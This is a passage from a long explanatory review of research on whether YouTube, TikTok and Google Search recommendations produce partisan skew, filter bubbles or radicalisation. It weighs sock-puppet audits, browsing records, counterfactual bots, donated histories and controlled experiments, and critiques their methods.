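The New York University Abu Dhabi group that had found that YouTube's recommendations leaned left later found a Republican skew on TikTok. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new accounts a week from 30 April 2024, located in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos aligned with one party for a day, then watched the For You page for six days in batches of ten videos, with an hour between batches. Some accounts in Georgia skipped the first day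 and served as a neutral comparison.

Three language models decided by majority vote whether each video was political and whether it supported or attacked either party. They worked from English transcripts, which existed for only 23% of the distinct videos recommended. The researchers checked a large sample of the rest and found a similar partisan balance.

Republican accounts got about 11.8% more videos aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. PsyPost's *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* gives the first figure as 11.5%. It isn't clear whether these figures are relative differences or percentage points. If 60% of the Democratic accounts' partisan videos matched their party, the Republican figure would be about 67% if the difference is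 relative and 72% if it is in percentage points.

Most of the skew came from videos attacking a party, and a Democrat who sees a video mocking a Democratic politician isn't necessarily seeing a case for voting Republican.

The skew appeared in all three states. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether popularity could explain it by simulating feeds in which a video's chance of being recommended depended on its likes, comments, shares or channel size. None of these simulations reproduced the skew. TikTok might have used another measure of engagement that outsiders can't see, but the researchers calculated that, to explain the skew, Republican and Democratic videos would have to differ 98 times as much on that measure as they did in likes.

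That makes ordinary popularity an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone at TikTok intended the skew. Viewing habits could produce it if, for example, Democrats finished videos attacking their own party more often than Republicans finished videos attacking theirs. The researchers tested a related explanation based on the politics of each video's commenters, and it didn't explain the skew.

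Both groups of accounts received more videos from their own side as the election approached, and the increase was larger for Republicans. Each week's accounts were new, so the increase must come from changes in the campaign, in the available videos or in TikTok's software, not from a feedback loop creating a filter bubble within one account. During each account's week, political recommendations jumped after the first day of training, then declined but stayed well above the neutral accounts' level.

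The team had planned to run the experiments until after the January 2025 inauguration, but TikTok's bot detection stopped them on 11 November. Of 567 attempts, 323 produced usable data. *Nature* published a later version, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), also based on 323 experiments.

### What YouTube recommends by default

To judge how a viewing history affects recommendations, researchers also need to know what YouTube recommends without one. In that case, its short-video feed seems to recommend entertainment. For *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) started from 2,124 Shorts about the South China Sea dispute, 281 about Taiwan's January 2024 election and 2,137 from YouTube's general categories. They opened each Short in a browser with no history and scrolled through the next 50 videos. They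 then used the language model GPT-4o to label each video's topic, emotional tone and relevance to the starting subject.

Relevance to the South China Sea or the Taiwan election fell almost to zero at the first recommendation, whether the browser played each video for 3 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute. Entertainment soon dominated, and the tone became more joyful. On the general trails, politics fell from about 10% of videos to almost none. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) used still images from the videos instead of transcripts, and again found that political and general topics led to different patterns of recommendations.

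Cakmak and colleagues interpret the drift as a bias against political content. That may be right, but they didn't test a narrow nonpolitical subject. If recommendations that started from a beekeeping video also turned to comedy after one video, the bias would be against niche subjects. The browsers also played every video for the same length of time, which gave YouTube no evidence of a preference for politics. Someone who watches the South China Sea video twice and swipes past the comedy might get quite a different feed.

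The default was much more political in another part of YouTube, the French "National News" section. Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, audited this section from 17 January to 10 April 2022, the day of the first round of the presidential election. In each of more than 12,000 sessions, a browser with no history played a random video from the section for about five minutes, then let autoplay choose four more.

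The researchers labelled the 1,000 most frequently recommended sources. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of television, radio, newspapers and news websites fell by 29%, while those of channels native to YouTube rose by 27%. Among politicians' channels, those on the far left received 444,116 recommendations and those on the far right received 150,927, while the left, centre and right each received fewer than 700.

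These counts can't all be correct, because the politicians are a subset of the YouTube-native channels, which had roughly 300,000 recommendations in all, rising from 51,000 at the first step to 65,000 at the fifth. The order is probably right, since another part of the analysis has about 88,000 far-left cases, 15,000 far-right cases and only a few hundred for each of the other camps.

A larger problem is that Figeac and colleagues gave political labels only to YouTube-native channels. A centrist minister's interview on a television channel counted as television, not as centrist content. The sample also included few moderate politicians' channels (five on the left and two in the centre), possibly because moderate politicians used YouTube less. The researchers say they can't tell how far the recommendations reflected the supply of videos.

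Far-left and far-right videos dominated the recommendations from the first step, and their dominance grew only slightly afterwards. After a far-left video, the odds of another far-left recommendation were about seven times the baseline. For the far right, they were about 14 times the baseline. The current video therefore had a considerable effect, but it mostly maintained an existing imbalance. These results don't show what would happen to someone with a long viewing history.

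### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Audit | Where and when | What the account watched during measurement | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | YouTube homepage and "up next", before August 2022 | Every "up next" suggestion | Politics of Twitter users who shared the video; lists of channels |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (YouTube) | App homepage, December 2022 to January 2023 | A set list, then the top recommendation | Category of the channel |
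| Tomlein and colleagues | Beside the current YouTube video, March 2021 | A set list | Whether the video promotes or debunks a theory |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (TikTok) | For You page, April to November 2024 | Whatever appeared | Party the video supports or attacks |
| Cakmak and colleagues | YouTube Shorts, published July 2025 | Whatever appeared, for a fixed time | Politics, entertainment or other |
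| Figeac and colleagues | French YouTube news, January to April 2022 | Whatever autoplay chose | Type of source; politician's party |

Some of the disagreement is about what to compare recommendations with. In the YouTube audit by Ibrahim and colleagues, half of the labelled recommendations were Far Right after an account had watched one Far Right video. The researchers describe YouTube as pulling users away from the extremes, because everything the account had watched was Far Right. But new accounts got almost no Far Right videos, so compared with them, YouTube had pushed the account a long way towards the Far Right. Similarly, very-right material made up 65.5% of top recommendations for Haroon and colleagues' very-right accounts, which was less than the share they had watched but much more than the 24.1% that centre accounts got.

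The labels may explain why one team found that YouTube leans right and the other that it leans left. If only conservatives share a clip from a mainstream conservative news programme, Haroon and colleagues would label it very right, while a label based on the channel might put it in the ordinary Right group. Their method would also label many ordinary videos as right-leaning if conservatives were more likely than liberals to post YouTube links on Twitter. The channel labels have the opposite problem, since they count every joke on a late-night talk show as Left. Neither finding is strong evidence about YouTube's overall political lean.

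An audit's results also depend on how its bots choose videos. Haroon and colleagues' bots accepted every suggestion, which can exaggerate what people would see, as in the amplification paradox. On TikTok or Shorts, a bot that watches every video for the same length of time shows no preference for politics, so the platform has no basis for continuing to recommend political videos.

An audit's results depend on when it was run, because both the software and the videos change. Tomlein and colleagues compared their results with Hussein and colleagues' from mid-2019. Among the top recommendations to accounts with an anti-vaccine history, the share of debunking videos had fallen from 29% to 9%, probably because of new videos about COVID-19. Some of the chemtrails results had changed because Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title. TikTok's recommendations skewed Republican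 in 2024, but in January 2026 Pecher and colleagues found that accounts interested in both sides got mostly left-leaning videos.

### Bots compared with real viewers

The main argument for sock-puppet accounts is that they isolate the effect of viewing history. Real people who watch very-left videos also differ from those who watch very-right ones in age, location, subscriptions and searches. Bots can also watch 40 anti-vaccine videos, which would be hard to justify asking a person to do.

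Researchers can also repeat a bot's run to measure how much its recommendations vary by chance, which they can't measure from a single volunteer's account. In a pilot for their audit, Tomlein and colleagues found that bots with identical instructions shared only about 70% of their recommendations, so they ran ten bots per subject.

The main objection to these audits is that their accounts don't behave like real viewers, who mix politics with music and cookery, subscribe to channels, abandon videos and come back a week later. YouTube may infer quite different interests from 100 partisan videos watched for 30 seconds each than from five partisan videos watched to the end among 95 about football. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their audit shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations, not what users do.

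This objection is much stronger against some findings than others. If a bot that accepts every suggestion ends up with extreme videos, that is weak evidence about a person who would have refused them. But if even that bot sees little change in its recommendations, then recommendations alone are unlikely to lead ordinary viewers with the same starting point to much more extreme videos. The exception is people actively looking for extreme videos, who would click on them more often than the bot does.

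Bot audits also can't measure how many people are affected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one viewer in 100 watches only very-right videos, and one in ten of those lets "up next" run for 20 videos. Even if Haroon and colleagues' 40% applied to them exactly, only four viewers in 10,000 would come across a listed channel this way. To replace the invented numbers with real ones, researchers would have to record what people watch.

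## What real people are shown and what they watch

Few people in the American studies watched extremist videos on YouTube, and most of the viewing was by subscribers to such channels. YouTube rarely led anyone else to these videos, although it readily recommended more of them to people already watching. The evidence comes from people who let companies or researchers record their browsing.

### How people reach far-right videos

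*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. The researchers labelled 974 political channels and recorded the page each person had visited just before each video. The table gives the percentage of views that followed each kind of page.

| Page visited just before | Far right | Right | Centre | Left |
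|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another website | 41.3 | 40.2 | 40.2 | 33.7 |
| Another YouTube video | 35.8 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 40.1 |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 10.7 |
| Channel page | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Search | 6.4 | 9.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |
| Other YouTube page | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

"Search" includes both YouTube's own search and search engines such as Google. It led directly to only 6% of far-right views, the lowest share for any political category. But searches may matter more than this suggests, because the table counts only the last page before each video. If someone searches for "border crime", watches a result and then clicks on three suggestions, only the first of the four views counts as coming from search. Recommendations can be undercounted in the same way. Someone might discover a channel through a recommendation and then open its page every evening for a year, and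 none of those later views would count as recommended.

The researchers stress that people were about twice as likely to reach a far-right video from elsewhere as from another YouTube video. But "elsewhere" includes the homepage, which is mostly recommendations. Counting views from both the homepage and other videos, recommendations could have led directly to about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% of views of left-leaning videos. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers can't use the records to follow people who switch between browser tabs. Recommendations probably did lead to many far-right views, but they don't seem to have mattered more for the far right than for the mainstream left.

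In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were slightly more common near the start. If recommendations pulled people towards the far right, these videos should become more common as a session goes on. In 80% of sessions, people watched only one video, so they never followed the "up next" list to another.

A drift over several months wouldn't show up in single sessions, so the researchers also grouped people by what they mostly watched each month. About 1% of the centre group and 4% of the right group moved to the far-right group the following month. People in the far-right group were also three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites. This suggests that they already liked such material, though some could have acquired the taste on YouTube first.

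The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and didn't grow. But the share of all viewing time spent on far-right videos rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The researchers estimated that 335,209 Americans watched at least one such video in an average month.

These records cover only desktop computers, and about twice as many people used YouTube on phones. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of watch time, well above any estimate based on the table. Phone users may rely on recommendations more than desktop users do.

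### Who watches extremist channels

The 2016–2019 records include what people clicked on, but not the suggestions they ignored. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded both for *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). Between July and December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved the recommendations beside each video they watched. The researchers distinguished extremist channels from "alternative" ones. The alternative group roughly matches the channels that Hosseinmardi and colleagues call "anti-woke" because those channels define themselves mainly by opposing progressive movements.

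Only 15% of participants watched any video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched any from an extremist one. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be as high as 4.6%. Mainstream news viewing was also concentrated, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of it.

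People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist videos. For alternative channels, the figure was 93%.

Many of the participants had answered a survey in late 2018 that measured hostile sexism, meaning resentment of women. Chen and colleagues estimated that someone with the lowest possible score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week, and someone with the highest possible score for 383 minutes. The second estimate is very uncertain (76 to 1,933 minutes), but the relationship is clear. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not after the researchers accounted for hostile sexism.

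The videos these people watched in 2020 can't have caused the attitudes they reported in the 2018 survey, but videos they watched before the survey might have. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to recommend less of what it calls borderline content, and some of the subscribers could have found their channels through the older version.

YouTube's recommendations depended heavily on what the person was already watching. When the video came from an alternative channel, 48% of the suggestions beside it were for alternative channels, and 41% of the suggestions beside extremist videos were for extremist channels. Suggestions of either kind were very rare beside mainstream news and other videos, which made up 96% of all viewing.

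To count rabbit holes, the researchers applied four conditions, one after another.

| Condition added | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Came from a less extreme kind of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

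Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended up at an extremist channel. The last two conditions are reasonable for measuring unsolicited exposure, but a count that uses them can't detect a rabbit hole that ends in a subscription. If someone follows one recommendation, subscribes and then watches 200 suggested videos from the same channel, the count includes at most the video they watched before subscribing. Liu and colleagues similarly note that recommendations may have first shown subscribers this material.

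### Real users who followed fixed rules

People normally choose which suggestions to click on. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* (2022), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues removed that choice by having real users follow a fixed rule, such as always choosing the third suggestion on the list. In autumn 2020, 527 people each started from one of 25 videos and clicked through 20 recommendations. YouTube could still personalise the suggestions using each person's history. The researchers describe the experiment in *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an article for Brookings, an American think tank.

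The researchers scored the politics of each video with a language model. They trained it on videos that people had shared in political forums on Reddit, assuming that a video shared in a conservative forum is probably conservative.

Liberals got slightly more liberal recommendations than conservatives did, but the two sets overlapped heavily. The range of views narrowed a little over the 20 steps. Everyone's recommendations also moved somewhat to the right, and this shift was much larger than the difference between liberals and conservatives.

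The published version weakens the case that YouTube's software caused the difference between the two groups. *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,639 users from the same season, some of whom could click on whatever interested them. Republicans got more conservative recommendations than other people when they could choose what to click, but not when they had to follow a rule. The working paper compared liberals with conservatives, so the comparisons aren't quite the same, but people's own clicks now seem the more likely cause.

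On average, recommendations still covered a smaller range of views as people went on, and they still moved towards moderately conservative videos for both Democrats and Republicans. They did not become more extreme in this experiment. The shift to the right may have occurred because YouTube hosts more conservative videos, or because such videos attract more views and likes, according to a blog post about the study, *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026).

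Brown and colleagues also report "content rabbit holes", meaning only that YouTube recommends videos similar to the current one. The two most recent videos had the most influence on the next recommendations. Each participant did the task in a single sitting, so any effect that takes weeks of clicking to develop would not have appeared.

### The few people an average can hide

A recommender could seriously harm three people in 100 and leave the rest unaffected, and the average would barely change. In their earlier analysis, Brown's team therefore looked at each person's path separately and found that 14 of the 527 people (about 3%) had ended up in a rabbit hole. They counted a path as a rabbit hole if its recommendations were more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all recommendations in the study and also covered a very narrow range of views.

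The 14 cases are hard to interpret because that threshold is relative. Some recommendations will always be more conservative than 95% of the others, even if none of the videos are extreme. But these people were following a rule about what to click for 20 steps, and someone who wanted extreme videos might have gone further.

About 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. If 1% of them followed an unsolicited recommendation to an extremist channel, as in Chen's 2020 sample, that would be about 2.5 million people in five months. With the margin of error, the range is roughly 0.7 million to 4.4 million.

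Participants who saw at least one extremist video but didn't subscribe to any extremist channel mostly probably didn't watch for long. They averaged 0.04 minutes of such videos a week, or less than a minute over the typical 19 weeks of recording. But anyone who started watching regularly would probably have subscribed and left this group, so we can't use this average to estimate how many people became regular viewers.

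Julie Millican of Media Matters, a group that monitors right-wing misinformation, told Popular Science that even a small number of radicalised viewers can have deadly consequences. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author of Chen's, said in Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views* that YouTube was still hosting extremist videos for free and funnelling them to subscribers. Both points are compatible with the data. The studies are good evidence that YouTube wasn't sending a large proportion of ordinary viewers to extremists after 2019, but they measure only exposure, which can be dangerous even when it is rare.

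### Counterfactual bots

In their counterfactual bot experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had four bots watch the first 60 videos in a real person's history. One bot then continued with the person's history, while the other three followed recommendations. One always played the top "up next" suggestion, another picked at random from the top 30 "up next" suggestions, and the third picked at random from the top 15 videos on the homepage. While copying the person's history, the bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and paused for half as long. A positive gap between the person's videos and those of a bot that followed recommendations means that the person's choices were more partisan than the recommendations.

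They did this in early 2023 for 125 viewing histories, usually testing each one two or three times because YouTube's suggestions vary by chance. Of these, 32 were mostly centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right news. Histories with that much far-right news made up only about 1% of the full sample, so a random selection would have included hardly any.

On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's history. For "up next", the researchers' fitted formula is approximately

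gap = 0.029 + 0.003*F* − 0.001*C*

where *F* and *C* are the numbers of far-right and centrist videos among the first 60. For someone with 20 far-right and 30 centrist videos, the gap is 0.029 + 0.060 − 0.030 = 0.059. Channels' partisan scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, and any score above 0.16 counts as far right, so this is a fairly large difference. The gap didn't change as the bots went further along their paths. Individual videos varied widely, however, and the formula explains only about 5% of that variation.

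Homepage suggestions were the most moderate. The results were similar for people with far-left histories. They were also similar when bots copying the 17 heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' three most-visited channels.

The bots also helped explain an earlier finding from the 2016–2019 records. People who watched four far-right videos in one session later watched about 31 seconds more of such material per day than similar people who had never watched more than one in a session. Either YouTube had responded to the burst by recommending more such videos, or the people had become more interested in them. Bots that watched the same kind of burst and then followed recommendations got videos that were less partisan than those the real people went on to choose, which suggests that the people's interests had changed.

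"Less partisan" might not mean politically balanced, though. The researchers scored channels of all kinds, so a bot that moved from far-right commentary to football highlights would lower its average without watching anything from the other side. The result is also compatible with the audit by Haroon and colleagues, in which YouTube recommended mostly videos that matched the viewer's politics. A recommended video can share a person's politics and still be milder than what that person would have picked.

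### How quickly YouTube forgets

In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch either 30 or 120 videos from the histories of people who watched far-right material, then switch to videos from the history of someone who watched mostly moderate material. They recorded how long the bots continued to get far-right recommendations.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, the "up next" suggestions looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right videos. A longer far-right history made no difference. The homepage became roughly neutral on average after a similar number of videos, but a few far-right suggestions were still appearing after 90. These took longer to fade for the bots that had watched 120 far-right videos. This fits YouTube's statement that the homepage depends mainly on watch history, while "up next" suggestions depend mainly on the current video.

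Someone who watches three videos a day would take ten days to watch 30 videos and a month to watch 90. The bots followed a fixed list and never clicked on the far-right videos that remained on the homepage. A person trying to change habits who clicked on one every few days might keep getting the old recommendations for much longer. The bots also watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube could have responded differently to that than to a person watching at normal speed.

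### A baseline that recommendations helped to shape

Recommendations had already influenced the histories that the bots copied. This matters because a recommender can make someone's viewing more partisan even if its suggestions are, on average, less partisan than what the person watches.

In an invented example, a woman's videos have an average partisan score of 0.20. A bot that starts from the same point and always plays the top suggestion averages 0.10, so the experiment records a moderating effect. But the woman picks the most partisan video on each list of suggestions. Without suggestions from YouTube, she would have relied on links from friends and a couple of subscriptions, and averaged 0.15. The recommender has therefore raised her score from 0.15 to 0.20, even though always playing the top suggestion would have lowered it to 0.10.

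The opposite is also possible. Without suggestions, she might have gone straight to her favourite far-right channel every time and averaged 0.25. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it compares choosing from recommendations with simply following them, and never removes the recommendations.

The earlier browsing records limit how much of the baseline could have come directly from recommendations, because on desktop computers more than half of far-right views followed a page other than a YouTube video or the homepage. The indirect influence could be larger, since a recommended video that someone watched years ago may have led to a current subscription. The bots are strong evidence that YouTube wasn't offering far-right viewers more extreme videos than the ones they were choosing, but much weaker evidence about what those people would watch if YouTube had never recommended anything.

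### People whose views became more extreme

Unlike the studies above, Chandio and Nithyanand measured whether viewers' opinions became more extreme. They used the American viewing records from August 2021 to August 2022 that they had compared with channels' output, and surveyed 1,100 adults at the start and end of that year. Each person answered questions about two of five issues, such as abortion and immigration, and rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to support groups that break the law or use violence for their side.

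The researchers took each person's larger change on the two issues. They classed the person as "more extreme" if that change was more than one standard deviation above the average, which meant a rise of about 1.45 points. Of these 158 people, only 52 had watched enough YouTube to analyse. The comparison group was 286 people whose answers had changed less.

Over the year, the videos watched by the 52 contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the comparison group's. But the anger in their videos fell by roughly 30% between the first and last quarters, while it rose by about 11% in the comparison group's. If people had become more extreme by following ever angrier recommendations, the anger in their videos should have risen. They might have reacted to angry videos early in the year, but two surveys are too few to show when their views changed.

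The channels that the 52 people watched especially heavily used 40% more angry language than the channels they watched less than expected. Much of this gap could come from the difference between news and entertainment. About 70% of the heavily watched channels were news channels (including CNN, MSNBC, Fox and *The Ben Shapiro Show*), compared with 34% of the others.

Chandio and Nithyanand used Granger tests to find out whether producers or viewers changed first. The tests check whether knowing how angry the channels' videos were over the past few days improves a prediction of how angry the videos people watch today will be, beyond what past viewing already predicts. They then run the same check in reverse. Six of the 24 tests were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But the researchers reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for each test, which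 makes chance findings more likely. News events can also distort the results. When Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, channels may have reacted within hours and viewers over several days, without the channels changing anyone's taste.

The study has no record of what YouTube recommended. It links angry viewing with growing extremism in a small group, but it can't show whether recommendations, the videos or the year's events were responsible.

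### What Google shows and what people click on

On Google Search, the partisan difference comes mostly from what people choose. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues used a browser extension to save the results pages volunteers saw during the 2018 and 2020 American elections. They also recorded which results the volunteers followed and which sites they visited overall.

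Each news site had a score from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). The table shows how far apart the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their search results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they followed from the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

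The differences in what Google showed people were small and inconsistent, and search terms and characteristics such as age largely explained them. This suggests that past searches did little to create a filter bubble, at least for news during an election. Even after adjusting for people's queries, strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did. Strong Democrats showed no such difference from independents.

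*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) reports a similar result. Visitors who reached a news site through Google were more politically mixed than those who came by other routes. When people placed themselves on a left–right scale from 0 to 10, the average variance was 3.59 for Google visitors and 2.92 for the others.

Choosing search results is easier for a platform than choosing videos for a feed, because the person has already said what they want. Robertson and colleagues also used scores for whole websites, so they would have recorded no difference if Google had shown Democrats a newspaper's editorials and Republicans its crime reports. Still, their results agree with the YouTube search audits, in which people with different histories got nearly the same election videos.

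### Donated TikTok histories

TikTok is mainly a phone app, so browser extensions miss most of what people do on it. Researchers can instead ask users to request their data from TikTok and donate the file. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), researchers built a system that let people anonymise their files and choose what to include before sending them.

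A TikTok history can reveal more about recommendations than a YouTube history. Suggestions that a person doesn't click on don't appear in their YouTube watch history. TikTok's For You page plays each recommended video automatically, so the history can also include videos the person swiped away.

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and Zannettou (2024) used real users' data to label each video as exploitation if it matched an interest the person had already shown, or exploration if it did not. For someone who has liked two pottery videos, a third would be exploitation and a first video about sailing would be exploration. They checked the labels against feeds from bots and a random baseline, and examined how viewing time, likes and follows affect personalisation. The share of exploration determined how narrow the feed became in the two-topic model, and their method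 offers a way to estimate that share for real people.

Donated files can also cover long periods. Those in *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) span 170 to 450 days, compared with 15 days in the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues. But the researchers left out any videos in the donated files that were private or deleted by the time they looked them up. This could hide the most extreme material, which platforms are especially likely to remove. In the study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 20% of the YouTube videos were unavailable, including everything from the banned channel InfoWars, and the researchers had to estimate the missing political labels.

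Getting enough usable files is difficult too. For *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), researchers offered participants $5 for their TikTok history and received 466 files, but only 119 contained any record of what the person had watched. Chen and colleagues found that 0.6% of people did most of the extremist viewing on YouTube. If the same were true of TikTok, a sample of 119 would include, on average, fewer than one such person.

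## Experiments on whether narrowed recommendations change opinions

When researchers tilt video recommendations towards one side for a single session, people watch slightly more from that side, but their opinions hardly change. Experiments lasting weeks or months have found small changes in opinion, but most ran on text-based platforms, and none gave people narrower video recommendations for months.

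### A copy of YouTube with altered recommendations

Liu and colleagues built a website that looked and worked like YouTube so they could control what it recommended. They recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

| Study | Topic | Began | Recruited | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gun control | June 2021 | 2,583 | Balance of the recommendations |
| 2 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,442 | Balance of the recommendations |
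| 3 | Minimum wage | April 2022 | 2,826 | Balance of the recommendations |
| 4 | Minimum wage | May 2024 | 1,032 | Whether the videos grew more extreme |

After removing repeat participants and people who didn't engage with the site, they analysed 6,044 people from the first three studies.

Gun control divides Americans sharply by party, so opinions about it should be harder to change than opinions about the minimum wage, which is less partisan. The researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for ethical reasons, so the experiments don't cover some of the subjects that most worry critics of YouTube.

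In Studies 1 to 3, participants answered questions about the issue and came back a week later to watch videos. Liberals started with a liberal video, conservatives with a conservative one, and moderates with one or the other at random. After each video, the site offered four more, taken from YouTube's real recommendations. The "slanted" system offered three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the opposite side, while the "balanced" system offered two of each. Participants watched up to five videos and could skip ahead after 30 seconds, and sessions averaged 23 minutes. Participants then answered the questions again.

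The slanted system imitates a filter bubble, not a rabbit hole. When the researchers analysed transcripts of videos that YouTube actually recommended, they found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. To test a rabbit hole in Study 4, they therefore had to create one themselves. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed about equally extreme or became more extreme.

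### Effects on what people watched

The slanted system did change what people chose. Compared with the balanced system, it raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals picked by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. It also led moderates who started with a liberal video in Study 3 to stay 7.3 minutes longer, and those who started with a conservative video in Study 1 to leave 4.9 minutes sooner. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these "moderates" leaned left and didn't enjoy being offered another three conservative videos.

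The slanted system created a weak filter bubble, however, because it based its suggestions only on the last video watched. If a liberal clicked on the one conservative suggestion, three of the next four suggestions were conservative. If someone starts with a liberal video and then picks at random, the chance that the next video is liberal is 75%, followed by 63%, 56% and 53% for the three after that. The average is 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced system.

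A 12-point difference over four choices is about half a video, and the liberals' 6-point difference is about a quarter of a video. So the experiments compared groups that had all watched several videos about the same issue, and whose viewing differed by a couple of minutes. A feed based on months of watch history probably wouldn't switch to recommending the other side's videos after one click.

### Effects on opinions

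The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations had a detectable effect on this score in only two cases, both in Study 3. Conservatives shown slanted recommendations ended up 0.03 points more conservative than conservatives shown balanced ones, and for moderates who had started with a conservative video, the difference was 0.05 points in the same direction. Neither effect appeared in Study 2, which covered the same topic with people from a different survey pool. Slanted recommendations also had almost no detectable effect on trust in the media or on feelings about the other party.

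Studies 1 to 3 had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Moving one step on a five-point question changes its score by 0.25, so an effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every question. The experiments could therefore have missed a smaller effect, such as one person in 20 moving one step on every question.

The starting video had a clearer effect. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, which shows that the survey could detect persuasion. There was no clear difference among moderates with balanced recommendations. This doesn't establish that balance cancels out the first video's influence, because an effect can be statistically significant in one group and not in another even when the groups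 don't really differ. Most of the direct comparisons between slanted and balanced recommendations found no clear difference.

In Study 4, a series of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect on opinions than a series of equally extreme ones, although almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new. This study was much smaller than the others, so it could have missed effects large enough for them to detect.

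### One session against years of use

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that 23 minutes can't show what years of using YouTube do to people, and that they can't rule out effects on a small, susceptible group or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's recommender. They conclude that the lack of short-term effects suggests that polarisation caused by recommendations "is not everywhere". CSSLab, a University of Pennsylvania lab that took part in the research, makes a broader claim than the experiments support. Its summary, *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, says the findings contest the idea that filter bubbles and rabbit holes contribute to polarisation at all.

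Liu and colleagues also defend the length of their sessions. They reviewed ten years of persuasion experiments published in *PNAS* and found that the median exposure lasted 101 seconds. In one of these experiments, videos averaging 52 seconds changed people's views on immigration and welfare. If a minute of video can change opinions, a 23-minute session should be long enough to detect an effect.

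This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that the sessions were too short to persuade anyone, but a less convincing defence of the comparison between the two systems, because the groups' viewing differed by only about half a video.

It also doesn't deal with small effects that add up. Suppose each session shifts a person's score by 0.005, which is a quarter of the smallest effect that even the most sensitive of the three studies could reliably detect. Suppose also that a fraction *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next session. After many sessions, the total shift approaches

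0.005 / (1 − *r*)

| Share surviving until the next session | Eventual shift |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.50 |

A shift of 0.50 would take someone from the middle of the scale to one end, while 0.01 would hardly matter. The last row is probably unrealistic, since people would run out of new arguments to hear. But the impact of long exposure depends mostly on how long the effects last, which Liu and colleagues can't estimate because they surveyed people immediately after the videos.

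The recommendations in these experiments also didn't learn from participants' earlier viewing. Systems that do learn may have larger effects on what people watch. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that also rewarded engagement made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme material. This finding concerns what people consume rather than their opinions.

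These experiments are good evidence that an evening of slanted recommendations does not radicalise ordinary viewers, but much weaker evidence about effects that build up slowly.

### Searches that match existing beliefs

People can also get one-sided information when a search engine has no stored history about them, because their queries can reflect what they already believe. Someone who thinks coffee is bad for them may search for "caffeine health risks" and get pages about the risks, while someone who thinks it is good for them may search for "caffeine health benefits" and get pages about the benefits.

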